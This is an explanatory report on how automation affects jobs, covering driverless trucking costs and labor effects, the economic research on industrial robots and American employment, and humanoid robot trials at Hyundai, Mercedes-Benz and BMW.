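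Plans for later years are larger and less certain. The carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines intends to buy 500 Aurora-equipped trucks for delivery in 2027 and 2028, but as of spring 2026 the two companies had signed only a memorandum of understanding. Volvo plans to build hundreds of trucks with Aurora's system in 2027. Aurora's third-generation equipment, due to enter production in the second half of 2027, is meant for tens of thousands of trucks.

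### Kodiak and Volvo

Kodiak, another developer, started in an easier setting, hauling sand for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies oil wells in West Texas. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that 10 fully driverless trucks were working there at the end of September 2025, out of 100 that Atlas had committed to take. They had completed 5,200 paid hours without a driver, about as many as two people working 50 hours a week would work in a year.

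By the end of October 2026, Kodiak had not yet launched driverless trucks on the highway. Its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control, and the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). It had also made an agreement for 75 trucks (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking*, 2026).

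Volvo Autonomous Solutions, part of the Swedish truck maker, also carries freight in Texas, but it uses Aurora's software and does not plan to go driverless until early 2027. Its progress is therefore weak evidence of whether other developers can do what Aurora has done.

### What a driverless mile costs

Aurora now mostly runs the trucks itself, insures them and charges for moving the freight. From 2027 it wants customers to buy the trucks and pay it only for the driving. It aims to charge more than $2 a mile for the full service and more than $0.85 a mile for the driving alone, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

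At $0.85 a mile, Aurora's service would cost less than the drivers in an industry survey but more than a driver on median pay. The survey, by the American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's research group, put drivers' wages and benefits at just under $1.00 a mile in 2024. A heavy-truck driver on the median pay of $58,640 would cost about $73,300 a year, or $0.73 a mile, assuming benefits add a quarter to pay and the driver covers 100,000 miles a year.

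The larger gain may come from running the truck for more hours. Besides the 11-hour driving limit, a human driver can work only 60 hours in seven days, or 70 in eight, including time spent on tasks other than driving. Aurora reports that its driverless trucks for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week, which it converts to more than 225,000 miles a year. At 60 mph, the yearly figure works out to about 72 hours of driving a week, more than a person may legally do.

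A truck costs its owner money even when it is parked. Suppose the loan, insurance and other fixed costs come to $40,000 a year, an invented figure:

| | Driver in industry survey | Driver on median pay | Aurora's driving service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per truck per year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 225,000 |
| Driving, per mile | $1.00 | $0.73 | $0.85 |
| Fixed truck costs, per mile | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.18 |
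| Total | $1.40 | $1.13 | $1.03 |

If the driverless truck covered only 100,000 miles, it would cost $1.25 a mile in total, and the driver on median pay would be cheaper. So carriers that pay modest wages have reason to switch only if they can keep the trucks busy. Customers might also pay more for speed, since a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for the 10-hour rest that a driver must take on a 1,000-mile trip.

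The table makes the driverless truck look better than it should. It doesn't account for having to replace the truck sooner because of heavier use, or for the people who handle the freight at each end. Aurora hopes to charge $0.85 but has not yet shown that it can do so at a profit. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $6 million to earn $1 million of revenue, not counting research and overheads.

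### Work that people still do

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck before a trip | Technicians at the terminal |
| Loading and securing the cargo | Dock workers and drivers |
| Fueling | Terminal staff; Aurora is testing truck stops with a human supervisor |
| Weigh stations | Aurora is testing these with a human supervisor |
| Streets between the highway and the customer | Local drivers on some routes, software on others |
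| Situations the software can't resolve | Remote staff, who give it guidance but don't steer |
| Breakdowns and flat tires | Roadside mechanics |

Local driving matters most for jobs, and Aurora is already moving into it. Its trucks drive seven miles of ordinary streets to and from the highway in Houston. The company expects most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' facilities, and is preparing trucks to move inside customers' yards. Viscelli projected new hub jobs on the assumption that driverless trucks would stay on the highway. If they drive to the customer's door, many of those jobs won't appear.

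Some customers expect to keep their drivers on local work. Susan Adzick, president of the restaurant supplier McLane Restaurant, said in Aurora's shareholder letter that its drivers would focus on the last mile and remain "the face of our company to customers." Restaurant deliveries are harder to automate than trips between warehouses because they usually involve unloading and carrying goods.

Remote support creates jobs, but probably few. As a hypothetical example, if one person could support 10 trucks, a fleet of 200 would need 20 people on duty. Staffing each post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or 84 people in all. If each person could support 30 trucks, a ratio that is also hypothetical, the fleet would need only 28 people. Developers have a strong incentive to increase the number of trucks each person supports.

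### How many drivers the trucks could replace

At 225,000 miles a year, one driverless truck covers the distance of 2.25 drivers who each drive 100,000 miles. If people keep doing the deliveries and other work at each end, the loss is smaller. On Viscelli's figures, highway driving takes up 53 to 60 percent of a long-haul driver's working time, which gives the right-hand column:

| Driverless trucks | Miles per year | Drivers who would cover the same miles | Jobs lost if people keep the other work |
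|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.6 million | 56 | 30 to 34 |
| 200 | 45 million | 450 | 240 to 270 |
| 1,000 | 225 million | 2,250 | 1,190 to 1,350 |

Even 2,250 jobs is less than 1 percent of long-haul drivers, whichever count is used. In the federal model described earlier, about that many people leave long-haul trucking every two weeks.

The assumption of 225,000 miles per truck per year is also generous. At that rate, about two trucks could cover the roughly 35,000 driverless miles that Aurora added each month in spring 2026. If 200 trucks each drove 100,000 miles a year, they would do the work of 200 drivers at most.

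These numbers are too small to show which national forecast is right. The Sun Belt stage in Mohan and Vaishnav's study would affect 30,000 to 55,000 jobs, or roughly 13,000 to 24,000 trucks at 2.25 drivers each. At 1,000 trucks a year, Roush would need 13 to 24 years to equip that many. But a factory that supplies tens of thousands of equipment kits would quickly shorten that time, so the number of trucks built in 2027 and 2028 will be a much better guide to which forecast is right than the number on the road now.

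Aurora estimates a far larger market. It expects to be able to serve 60 billion miles of trucking a year by 2028, including California. At 100,000 miles a year per driver, that is the work of 600,000 drivers, more than any of the counts of long-haul drivers above, so the company must be including many shorter trips. The estimate covers all the trucking Aurora could compete for, and the company does not plan to build enough trucks by 2028 to serve more than a small part of it.

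### Whether there is a driver shortage

Developers often say that driverless trucks will do jobs that carriers can't find people to fill. The American Trucking Associations estimated in 2021 that the industry was short of about 80,000 drivers, and it projects a shortage twice as large in 2030. It calculates these figures by comparing the number of drivers with the number needed to move the country's freight.

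The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, says there is no shortage of drivers. It says plenty of people have the required license, but large carriers push them out with low pay, unpaid waiting and weeks away from home. In a 2019 article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the market for truck drivers works about as well as the markets for other manual occupations, with people moving into trucking when it pays better than their alternatives. If so, higher pay should eventually close any shortage.

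Turnover figures support the critics. Large truckload fleets lose drivers many times faster than less-than-truckload carriers, which pay better. Both need drivers with the same basic license to drive heavy trucks on the same highways, so a national shortage of qualified people would not by itself explain the difference.

Some routes, such as Fort Worth to El Paso, are still hard to staff at the pay carriers offer. A driverless truck on such a route may take a job nobody wanted at that wage, but it also means the carrier doesn't have to raise the wage. Layoff counts would not include this loss to drivers.

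Federal policy has meanwhile reduced the supply of drivers. In February 2026 the Department of Transportation issued a final rule limiting commercial licenses for foreigners without permanent residence to people on a few kinds of work visa. An earlier emergency version had run into trouble in court. About 200,000 people held such licenses, and the department estimated that some 194,000 of them would no longer qualify. That is more than 400 times the number of drivers that 200 Aurora trucks could replace. The estimate is a forecast of lost eligibility, not a count of people who have stopped driving. Because people can generally keep a license until it expires, the effect on supply should build over several years.

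The rule makes layoffs from driverless trucks less likely for now, because carriers that lose drivers have vacancies to fill. It also gives carriers more reason to buy the trucks. If a shortage of drivers pushes pay from $0.73 to $1.00 a mile, the saving in the cost table above grows from $0.10 a mile to $0.37.

None of the company announcements or news articles described here reports a driver being laid off because of these trucks. That is weak evidence that nobody has been, because carriers rarely announce such layoffs and could cut jobs by hiring fewer people. But with only 25 trucks in service, and observers in most of them until recently, the trucks could have replaced few drivers. Hirschbach's 500 trucks would be a better test because, at 225,000 miles each, they would do the highway driving of more than 1,100 people, enough to noticeably affect one carrier's hiring.

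## Industrial robots in American factories, 1990 to 2007

Driverless trucks are too new to show much about lost jobs, but economists have decades of data on industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated that robots had eliminated about 400,000 American jobs by 2007 and slightly lowered wages. Their evidence that robots hurt particular places, such as towns that make cars, is strong, but turning those local losses into a national total required assumptions that some economists reject.

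The United States had about 0.4 industrial robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. The car industry had 38 percent of all robots, electronics 15 percent, and plastics and chemicals 10 percent. These figures use the definition of the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, which excludes looms because they have only one purpose and cranes because they need an operator.

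### A robot score for each local labor market

The federation surveys robot suppliers and reports how many robots each industry has in each country, but not where in the country they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated each place's exposure from its mix of industries. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and gave each one a score:

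Exposure(c) = Σ ℓ(c, i) × APR(i)

Here ℓ(c, i) is the share of workers in zone *c* who had jobs in industry *i* in 1970, before robots became common. APR(i), the "adjusted penetration of robots", is the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry. The sum runs over 19 industries. The score is measured in robots per thousand workers, unlike an occupation's exposure, which is a share of tasks.

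The growth in robots comes from five European countries:

APR(i) = average over the five countries of [(M₂₀₀₇ − M₁₉₉₃) ÷ L₁₉₉₀ − g × M₁₉₉₃ ÷ L₁₉₉₀]

M is the number of robots in the industry, L is its workforce in thousands, and g is the growth of its output between 1993 and 2007. The last term removes the robots an industry would have added just by growing. It makes little difference because there were few robots in 1993.

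Suppose that a country's car industry had 1,000 workers in 1990, 5 robots in 1993 and 20 in 2007, and that its output grew by 40 percent. Its adjusted growth is 15 − 0.4 × 5, or 13 robots per thousand workers. If furniture makers added only 0.5 robots per thousand workers and other industries added none, two invented towns would score as follows:

| | Share of workers in car plants | Share in furniture plants | Exposure |
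|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 5% | 0.10 × 13 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 |
| Town B | 1% | 14% | 0.01 × 13 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

Both towns have 15 percent of their workers in factories, but Town A is more than six times as exposed to robots. Researchers who compare them are therefore less likely to mistake the general decline of factory work for an effect of robots.

### Why they counted robots in Europe

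American robot purchases would have been a misleading measure because they depend on things that also affect jobs directly. A car maker might buy robots because its union has won higher wages, or stop buying them because of a recession in Detroit. The higher wages or the recession would also change employment.

To isolate the robots that American factories bought because the technology had improved, Acemoglu and Restrepo used adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. If car plants in Italy and Sweden installed many robots, robots must have become good at making cars, and a recession in Detroit can't explain those purchases. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its factories were a poor guide to American ones. In earlier work they had traced much of Europe's lead to aging, which leaves factories short of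 middle-aged production workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated the effect in two steps, using a method that economists call instrumental variables. They first measured how well the European score predicts American robot adoption, and found that each extra robot per thousand workers in the European score went with about 1.15 more in the American one. They then found that the share of people with a private-sector job fell by 0.45 percentage points for each extra robot per thousand workers in the European score. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives a fall of 0.39 percentage points for each extra American robot per thousand workers.

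The federation has no breakdown of American robots by industry before 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the growth from 2004 to 2007 to cover fourteen years. Filling the gap in another way gave almost the same estimate, 0.40 instead of 0.39. They allocated the roughly 30 percent of robots with no recorded industry in proportion to the rest. They had no direct evidence that exposed zones had more robots, but they found more firms there that install and program them.

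### The effect on exposed places

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Compared with other commuting zones | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a private-sector job | −0.39 percentage points | −0.20 percentage points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | 3.3 |

American employers added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, or roughly one per thousand workers. The table therefore shows both the effect of adding one robot per thousand workers and the approximate total effect over the period.

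Robots were spread very unevenly. Exposure in Omaha, at the 25th percentile, was about one point lower than in Pittsburgh, at the 75th. Exposure in Detroit was about nine points higher than in West Palm Beach. At 0.45 percentage points of employment per point of exposure, robots would explain a gap of about four percentage points between the latter two cities in how the share of people with jobs changed.

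Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that one robot does the work of about three people, which accounts for about half of the six jobs lost for each robot. The rest of the loss comes from local spending. When factory workers lose their jobs or take pay cuts, they spend less at nearby shops and on house repairs, and those businesses cut jobs too. Factory jobs made up only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall in employment, so most of the lost jobs were in other businesses, which may never have owned a robot.

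Within manufacturing, the losses were in the industries that bought many robots: cars, plastics and chemicals, metals, electronics, and food and drink. Other factories showed no significant effect. Machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders lost the most work. Outside manufacturing, jobs disappeared in construction, retail and personal services.

The employment rate fell more for men than for women, by 0.57 against 0.34 percentage points. Men's job losses were mainly in factories, while women's were mainly elsewhere. Wages fell most for people with low and middling pay. Among workers without a college degree, wages fell for all but the best-paid 15 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gains for people with master's degrees or doctorates.

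About three-quarters of the people who no longer had jobs had stopped looking for work, and the rest counted as unemployed. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose. Migration explained little of the job loss. In one version of the estimates, employment fell by 2 percent for each extra robot per thousand workers, and population decline accounted for only 0.5 percentage points of that. House prices and rents fell in the exposed zones, so homeowners there would have found it harder to sell and move somewhere with more work.

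These figures don't show how many people robots displaced, because Acemoglu and Restrepo compared census data on places at different dates and didn't follow individual workers. A zone's employment can fall because factories lay people off or because they stop hiring, and the results look the same in both cases.

### From local losses to a national total

Applying the local estimate to the whole country would wrongly give 756,000 lost jobs, because the estimate measures only how much worse exposed zones did than other zones. It misses any benefit that reached all zones. If Detroit makes cars more cheaply, for example, buyers in Omaha have more money for other things, and shareholders all over the country may earn more.

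To estimate these benefits, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model of commuting zones that trade with one another. In its simplest form, before trade is added, the change in a zone's employment is:

(−displacement effect + productivity effect × cost saving − income effect) × exposure

The income effect is the tendency of people to work a little less when they have more income from other sources. Whether robots add or remove jobs overall depends mostly on how much cheaper they are than workers. If they are only slightly cheaper, jobs disappear and prices hardly fall. If they are much cheaper, lower prices can raise demand enough to create more jobs than the robots take.

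"Robots and Jobs" assumes that a robot does a task for about 30 percent less than the workers it replaces, and that people spend about a quarter of their money on goods traded between commuting zones. It then sets two unknown quantities so that its model matches the local estimates. These are how readily people stop working when wages fall and how quickly robot services become more expensive as demand for them grows. In the resulting model, firms that make and install robots keep much of the gain by charging more, so prices for everyone else fall by less.

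The benefits to other zones cancel nearly half of the local losses, leaving a net loss of about 400,000 jobs. The total changed little when Acemoglu and Restrepo tried other values for the main assumptions. But all these checks used the same model, so they can't test whether the model is right.

Even without that doubt, the total is imprecise because the local estimate of 0.39 has a standard error of 0.09. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.21 and 0.57. If the national loss changes in proportion, it would be roughly 200,000 to 600,000 jobs.

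### Whether the car industry explains the result

The share of workers in the car industry explains 67 percent of the variation in robot exposure between zones. The study might therefore show only that car-making areas did badly from 1990 to 2007 for reasons unrelated to robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by splitting each zone's score into robots in car plants and robots everywhere else:

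| Source of exposure | Effect on employment (standard error) | Effect on wages (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Car industry | −0.46 points (0.07) | −0.91% (0.12) |
| All other industries | −0.37 points (0.12) | −0.72% (0.33) |

Robots outside the car industry reduced employment by nearly as much, and the difference between the two rows is well within the margin of error. Leaving out the ten most exposed zones, which include Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, raised the estimated employment loss to 0.57 points.

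The evidence that robots lowered wages is weaker than the evidence that they reduced employment. When Acemoglu and Restrepo analyzed the 1990s and the 2000s as separate periods, the wage effect of robots outside the car industry was −1.14 percent with a standard error of 0.74, so it could have been zero. The same analysis still found job losses outside the car industry.

### Whether other trends explain it

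Industries that bought robots increased their output faster than other industries while their employment fell. This pattern fits automation, not an existing decline caused by falling demand. Within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots were generally not the ones facing the most competition from Chinese imports. Controlling for those imports, the decline of routine jobs and each zone's population hardly changed the estimates. However, the estimated employment effect is about 30 percent smaller without a separate control for textiles, paper and printing, which shrank for reasons unrelated to robots.

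Acemoglu and Restrepo also checked whether the exposed places were already losing jobs before robots arrived. They compared each zone's later exposure with its change in employment between 1970 and 1990 and found almost no relationship (an estimate of 0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.07).

That result gives large cities more weight than small towns. When every zone counts equally, the earlier decline is 0.22 points, about 40 percent as large as the later loss estimated the same way. Its standard error is 0.15, so it could be chance, but smaller towns may already have been declining. Controlling for the earlier decline barely changes the later effect, which is the best reason to think that robots made things worse there too.

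### Whether the national loss is real, and whether it is large

The most detailed criticism was *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), by Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement. They were responding to an earlier draft, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) put the national effect on employment at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, which they converted to 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. The published estimate is near the bottom of that range.

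Mishel and Bivens accepted the local estimates, which they called high-quality, but rejected the national ones. Their main objection was that the model assumes a labor market in balance in both 1990 and 2007, so total spending in the economy plays no part. The government and the central bank can raise spending when jobs are scarce, which would create work in every zone, but a comparison between zones can't detect an effect that is the same in all of them. They also objected that the model leaves out unions, since replacing jobs in highly unionized industries with robots may lower wages by reducing workers' bargaining power.

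The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the national loss was zero. The Economic Policy Institute acknowledges that the missing effects could also make the loss larger, because robots may shift income to wealthy owners who save more of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo urge more caution about their national figures than their local ones.

Mishel and Bivens had a stronger case that the job losses were small. Even the draft's highest estimate, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, comes to about 40,000 a year. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points between 2000 and 2016, about twelve times the draft's largest estimate for robots. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's own figures, the local effect of Chinese imports was about 2.5 times that of robots. They agree that job losses from robots have been limited so far, because the country has few of them.

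Mishel and Bivens also argued that unemployment would have kept rising if automation destroyed jobs overall, but it fell from 10 percent in 2009 to under 5 percent in 2017. This decline is weaker evidence than it looks because the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for a job, as most people who lost work to robots in the exposed zones did.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as automation. Zones with more investment in computers and other equipment did no worse than others, and by some measures did better. Mishel and Bivens concluded that automation as a whole had been good for working-class Americans. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that robots are different because they take over people's tasks, while most other equipment helps people do their work. Their reading fits the evidence better, since a company can buy a lot of equipment without automating anything.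 But the same evidence makes the robot study a poor basis for predicting the effect of new technology in general.

The institute still held this position in 2024, when Bivens and Zipperer, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blamed inequality and weak wage growth on employers' excess power.

The local effect of robots on employment was about 40 percent smaller between 1990 and 2014 than between 1990 and 2007, while the effect on wages was about 40 percent larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that some of the lost jobs came back as wages in the exposed zones fell. If so, a count of lost jobs increasingly understates the harm, because more of it takes the form of lower pay.

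### Evidence from other countries

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but robots didn't reduce its total employment. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues studied German local labor markets from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), using a similar measure of exposure to robots. Robots reduced factory employment, but new jobs in business services offset the loss.

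They also had records of individual workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo lacked. Robots didn't make factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with the same employer, and many moved to a different occupation there. The factory jobs disappeared because companies hired fewer young people.

German factories therefore lost jobs without displacing many workers. This may be partly because strong unions and workplace councils give employers a reason to retrain people. It is unclear from the local estimates whether American factories did the same. The rise in disability and retirement claims in exposed zones suggests that some older workers did not get another job at the same plant, but fewer jobs for young people could explain much of the rest of the fall in employment.

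Companies that buy robots usually hire more people, so studies of individual companies can seem to contradict the American result. In *Competing with Robots*, Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Those 598 employed about a fifth of all factory workers. They grew, but their competitors shrank, and total employment in the affected industries fell. In *Robots and Firms*, Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021) found that Spanish companies that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent on average, while those that didn't lost many jobs.

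If a company with 500 workers buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 550 workers, and each of its three rivals loses 30 workers as a result, the industry loses 40 jobs even though the only company with robots has been hiring. Job growth among robot makers' customers, even when truthfully reported, is therefore not evidence that robots add jobs overall.

Japan is the clearest exception. In *Robots and Employment*, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito (2024) used data on Japanese robots from 1978 to 2017 and relied on robot prices instead of adoption abroad. Welding robots, for example, became cheaper at a different rate from assembly robots, and car plants do more welding than electronics plants. The researchers found that when the robots an industry used became cheaper, it bought more of them and employed more people. The same was true of local labor markets.

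One possible reason for the difference is demand. Japanese car and electronics companies sold much of their output abroad in these decades, so lower costs could win them many new orders. As in the hypothetical bracket factory, a large enough rise in sales can create more work than the robots take over. The number of jobs lost per robot can therefore differ from the American result.

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries across several countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. This is compatible with most of the other studies, because average wages can rise while the people whose tasks robots take over end up worse off.

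### Robots installed since

American factories have continued to add robots, but slowly. They had 393,700 in 2024, 3 percent more than a year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). Companies installed 34,200 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 11,500, so roughly two out of three must have replaced old ones.

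Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot applies to additional robots. At that rate, 11,500 more robots would mean about 38,000 fewer jobs in a year, whereas counting all 34,200 installations would give almost 113,000. Both figures assume that robots still affect jobs as they did before 2007, which is uncertain.

Robot installations in the United States rose by 12 percent in 2025 to almost 38,500, the third-highest number on record, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The United States overtook Japan as the second-largest buyer, though China installed 354,000, about nine times as many. Preliminary figures in the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) show that the American car industry installed 13,500 robots, slightly fewer than in 2024. Food companies and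 businesses outside manufacturing accounted for the growth, so car towns may have a smaller share of any future job losses.

Germany has 469 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, and South Korea has 1,066, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The world average is 152.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated how robots would affect employment if they spread as fast as the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, thought possible in 2015. In its aggressive scenario, the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers by 2025, and the share of people with jobs would fall by one percentage point. That increase would have required 630,000 additional robots, at the study's rate of 120,000 for each extra robot per thousand workers. American factories had fewer than 400,000 robots in total in 2024, including those installed before 2015.

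## New robots in car plants and forecasts for factory jobs

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor, and they already do much of the factory work that suits them, such as welding car bodies. Car makers are now testing humanoid robots, which have arms, legs and hands roughly like a person's, for the work that remains. Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 of them into its factories over the next few years, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW have tried humanoids on working production lines. These projects are still too small to have replaced many people, and the best-known forecasts of factory job losses predate these robots.

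### What the new robots can do

A fixed arm repeats a programmed path. To weld a car door, it moves to the same points every time, so a person or another machine has to put each door in the same place. Much of the remaining manual work in a car plant is this kind of fetching and loading. Other jobs involve parts that bend, such as wiring and seat belts.

The newer robots use a type of AI called a vision-language-action model. The model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into a short movement, then repeats this with new images so the robot can correct its course. The robot can therefore pick up a part lying at any angle in a bin. To teach a new task, a trainer steers the robot through it by remote control, and the model learns from the recordings. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes trainers teaching Hyundai's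 robots this way.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released its first model that controls a humanoid's whole body, allowing a robot to walk to a table and pick up a watering can. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, engineers can adapt the model to any two-armed robot in a few hours. Programming a line of fixed arms takes much longer.

Old and new robots overlap in what they can do. Some fixed arms with cameras already pick parts out of bins, and wheeled sleds carry parts around many plants. A humanoid's main advantage is that one machine might do several of these jobs in aisles and at workstations laid out for people, so the company wouldn't have to rebuild the line. It is not yet clear whether this advantage justifies the added cost of legs.

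Reliability varies widely by task. In Google's laboratory tests, the version 2.5 model, released in November 2026, closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, while the earlier model had always failed. It moved a hanging mug to a table 75 percent of the time, up from 29 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). A factory could not use a robot that fails half the time, but these gains came within months.

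Robot hands are a weak point. In the July tests, robots with simple grippers succeeded in 89.6 percent of precise insertion tasks, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb only 36 percent of the time, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Fitting a seat belt or plugging in a wiring connector is closer to the light bulb task.

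### Hyundai's plan for Georgia

Hyundai Motor Group, the Korean car maker, bought control of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021 and agreed in July 2026 to buy the last outside stake. Boston Dynamics makes Atlas, a humanoid robot that stands 6 feet 2 inches tall and can lift 110 pounds briefly or hold 66 pounds steadily, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). Atlas's battery lasts about four hours, but the robot can walk to a charging station and change the battery itself.

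Atlas is due to start work at Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, in 2028 and may start at Kia's Georgia plant a year later. Its first job there will be parts sequencing, which means picking out each car's parts and arranging them in the order the cars come down the line. Boston Dynamics wants it to assemble parts by 2030. Hyundai kept to both dates in October 2026, according to *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026).

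The robots are still being trained. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that a center at the Georgia site, built to resemble a car plant, began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operations in September. In November, Hyundai sent Atlas to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world test there, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

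Hyundai's Georgia plant already has more than 300 robots in general assembly, where workers fit parts to the car body, its chief administrative officer, Brent Stubbs, told Hansen (2026) in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*. Most such plants have about 30 there. General assembly in Georgia also has 500 people. Some supervise machines from a tablet, and others still work seat belts into position or check that buttons snap into place.

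Each Atlas costs $130,000, and Hyundai expects to earn that back within two years, or $65,000 a year. At the median assembler's pay of $45,450, plus a quarter for benefits, a worker costs about $56,800 a year:

| What one Atlas does | Labor saved per year | Time to earn back $130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one worker on one shift | $56,800 | 2.3 years |
| Works two shifts at 60% of a person's speed | $68,200 | 1.9 years |
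| Works two shifts at a person's full speed | $113,600 | 1.1 years |

Atlas could therefore be slower than a person and still meet Hyundai's expectation, but it would have to work two shifts with little help. The table leaves out the costs of repairs, electricity and the staff who look after the robots, which would lengthen the payback time, but many car workers earn more than the median assembler, which would shorten it.

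Layoffs in Georgia are unlikely at first, because Hyundai has promised to employ 8,100 people at the site by 2031 in return for incentives worth about $2.1 billion. It had just over 3,800 at the end of 2025, so the workforce could double while the robots arrive. Any job losses would then fall on people Hyundai would otherwise have hired, or on workers at rival companies. Employment fell at French manufacturers whose competitors bought robots.

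### The Korean union's response

Hyundai's workers in South Korea have resisted the plan. When the company unveiled the new Atlas in January 2026, their union said the robot would not take on any role without the workers' agreement. The union began partial strikes in July and held its first full strike in a decade on August 21. It wanted higher bonuses, a later retirement age and job protection against AI and automation. It also asked Hyundai to pay production workers a fixed salary instead of an hourly wage, so that they would not earn less if robots reduced their hours.

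Hyundai and its union reached a preliminary deal on August 25. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports a 4.1 percent raise in base pay, plus bonuses, and 500 new technical workers by 2028. Hyundai also agreed to discuss employment with the union when it starts new businesses and to share information about new technology. 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that 61.55 percent of the 31,166 members who voted approved the deal.

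The union did not win a veto over robots. The 500 new jobs equal 1.6 percent of the members who voted, and the deal covers Korea, while Atlas starts in Georgia. Still, the strikes showed that a strong union can make automation expensive. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts Hyundai's losses at about 55,200 vehicles in production and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, while Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts the lost sales at more than 1 trillion won, or about $720 million. Pay was also in dispute, so robots account for only part of these losses.

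Hyundai's vice chairman, Jang Jae-hoon, has answered fears about job losses by pointing out that people will still have to operate, train and maintain the robots. But as with remote support for driverless trucks, the number of these jobs depends on how many robots each person looks after.

### Tests at Mercedes-Benz and BMW

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest robot model on November 10, 2026. Google had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, the maker of the humanoid Apollo 2, on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

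Google called the work a proof of concept and did not publish the number of attempts, the time each took or the speed of the line (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved considerably after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). If other tasks need as little training, robots could spread through a plant much faster than fixed arms did.

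A success rate of 96 percent may be too low for a car plant. If a line makes 60 cars an hour and each car needs one bracket, the robot would make 2.4 mistakes an hour, or one every 25 minutes. At the same success rate, if each car needed ten brackets, only about two-thirds of the containers would have all ten right. Someone would have to check the containers and fix the mistakes. But even an imperfect robot could reduce the number of workers. With one bracket per car and two minutes to fix each mistake, one person could in principle correct the work of a dozen robots.

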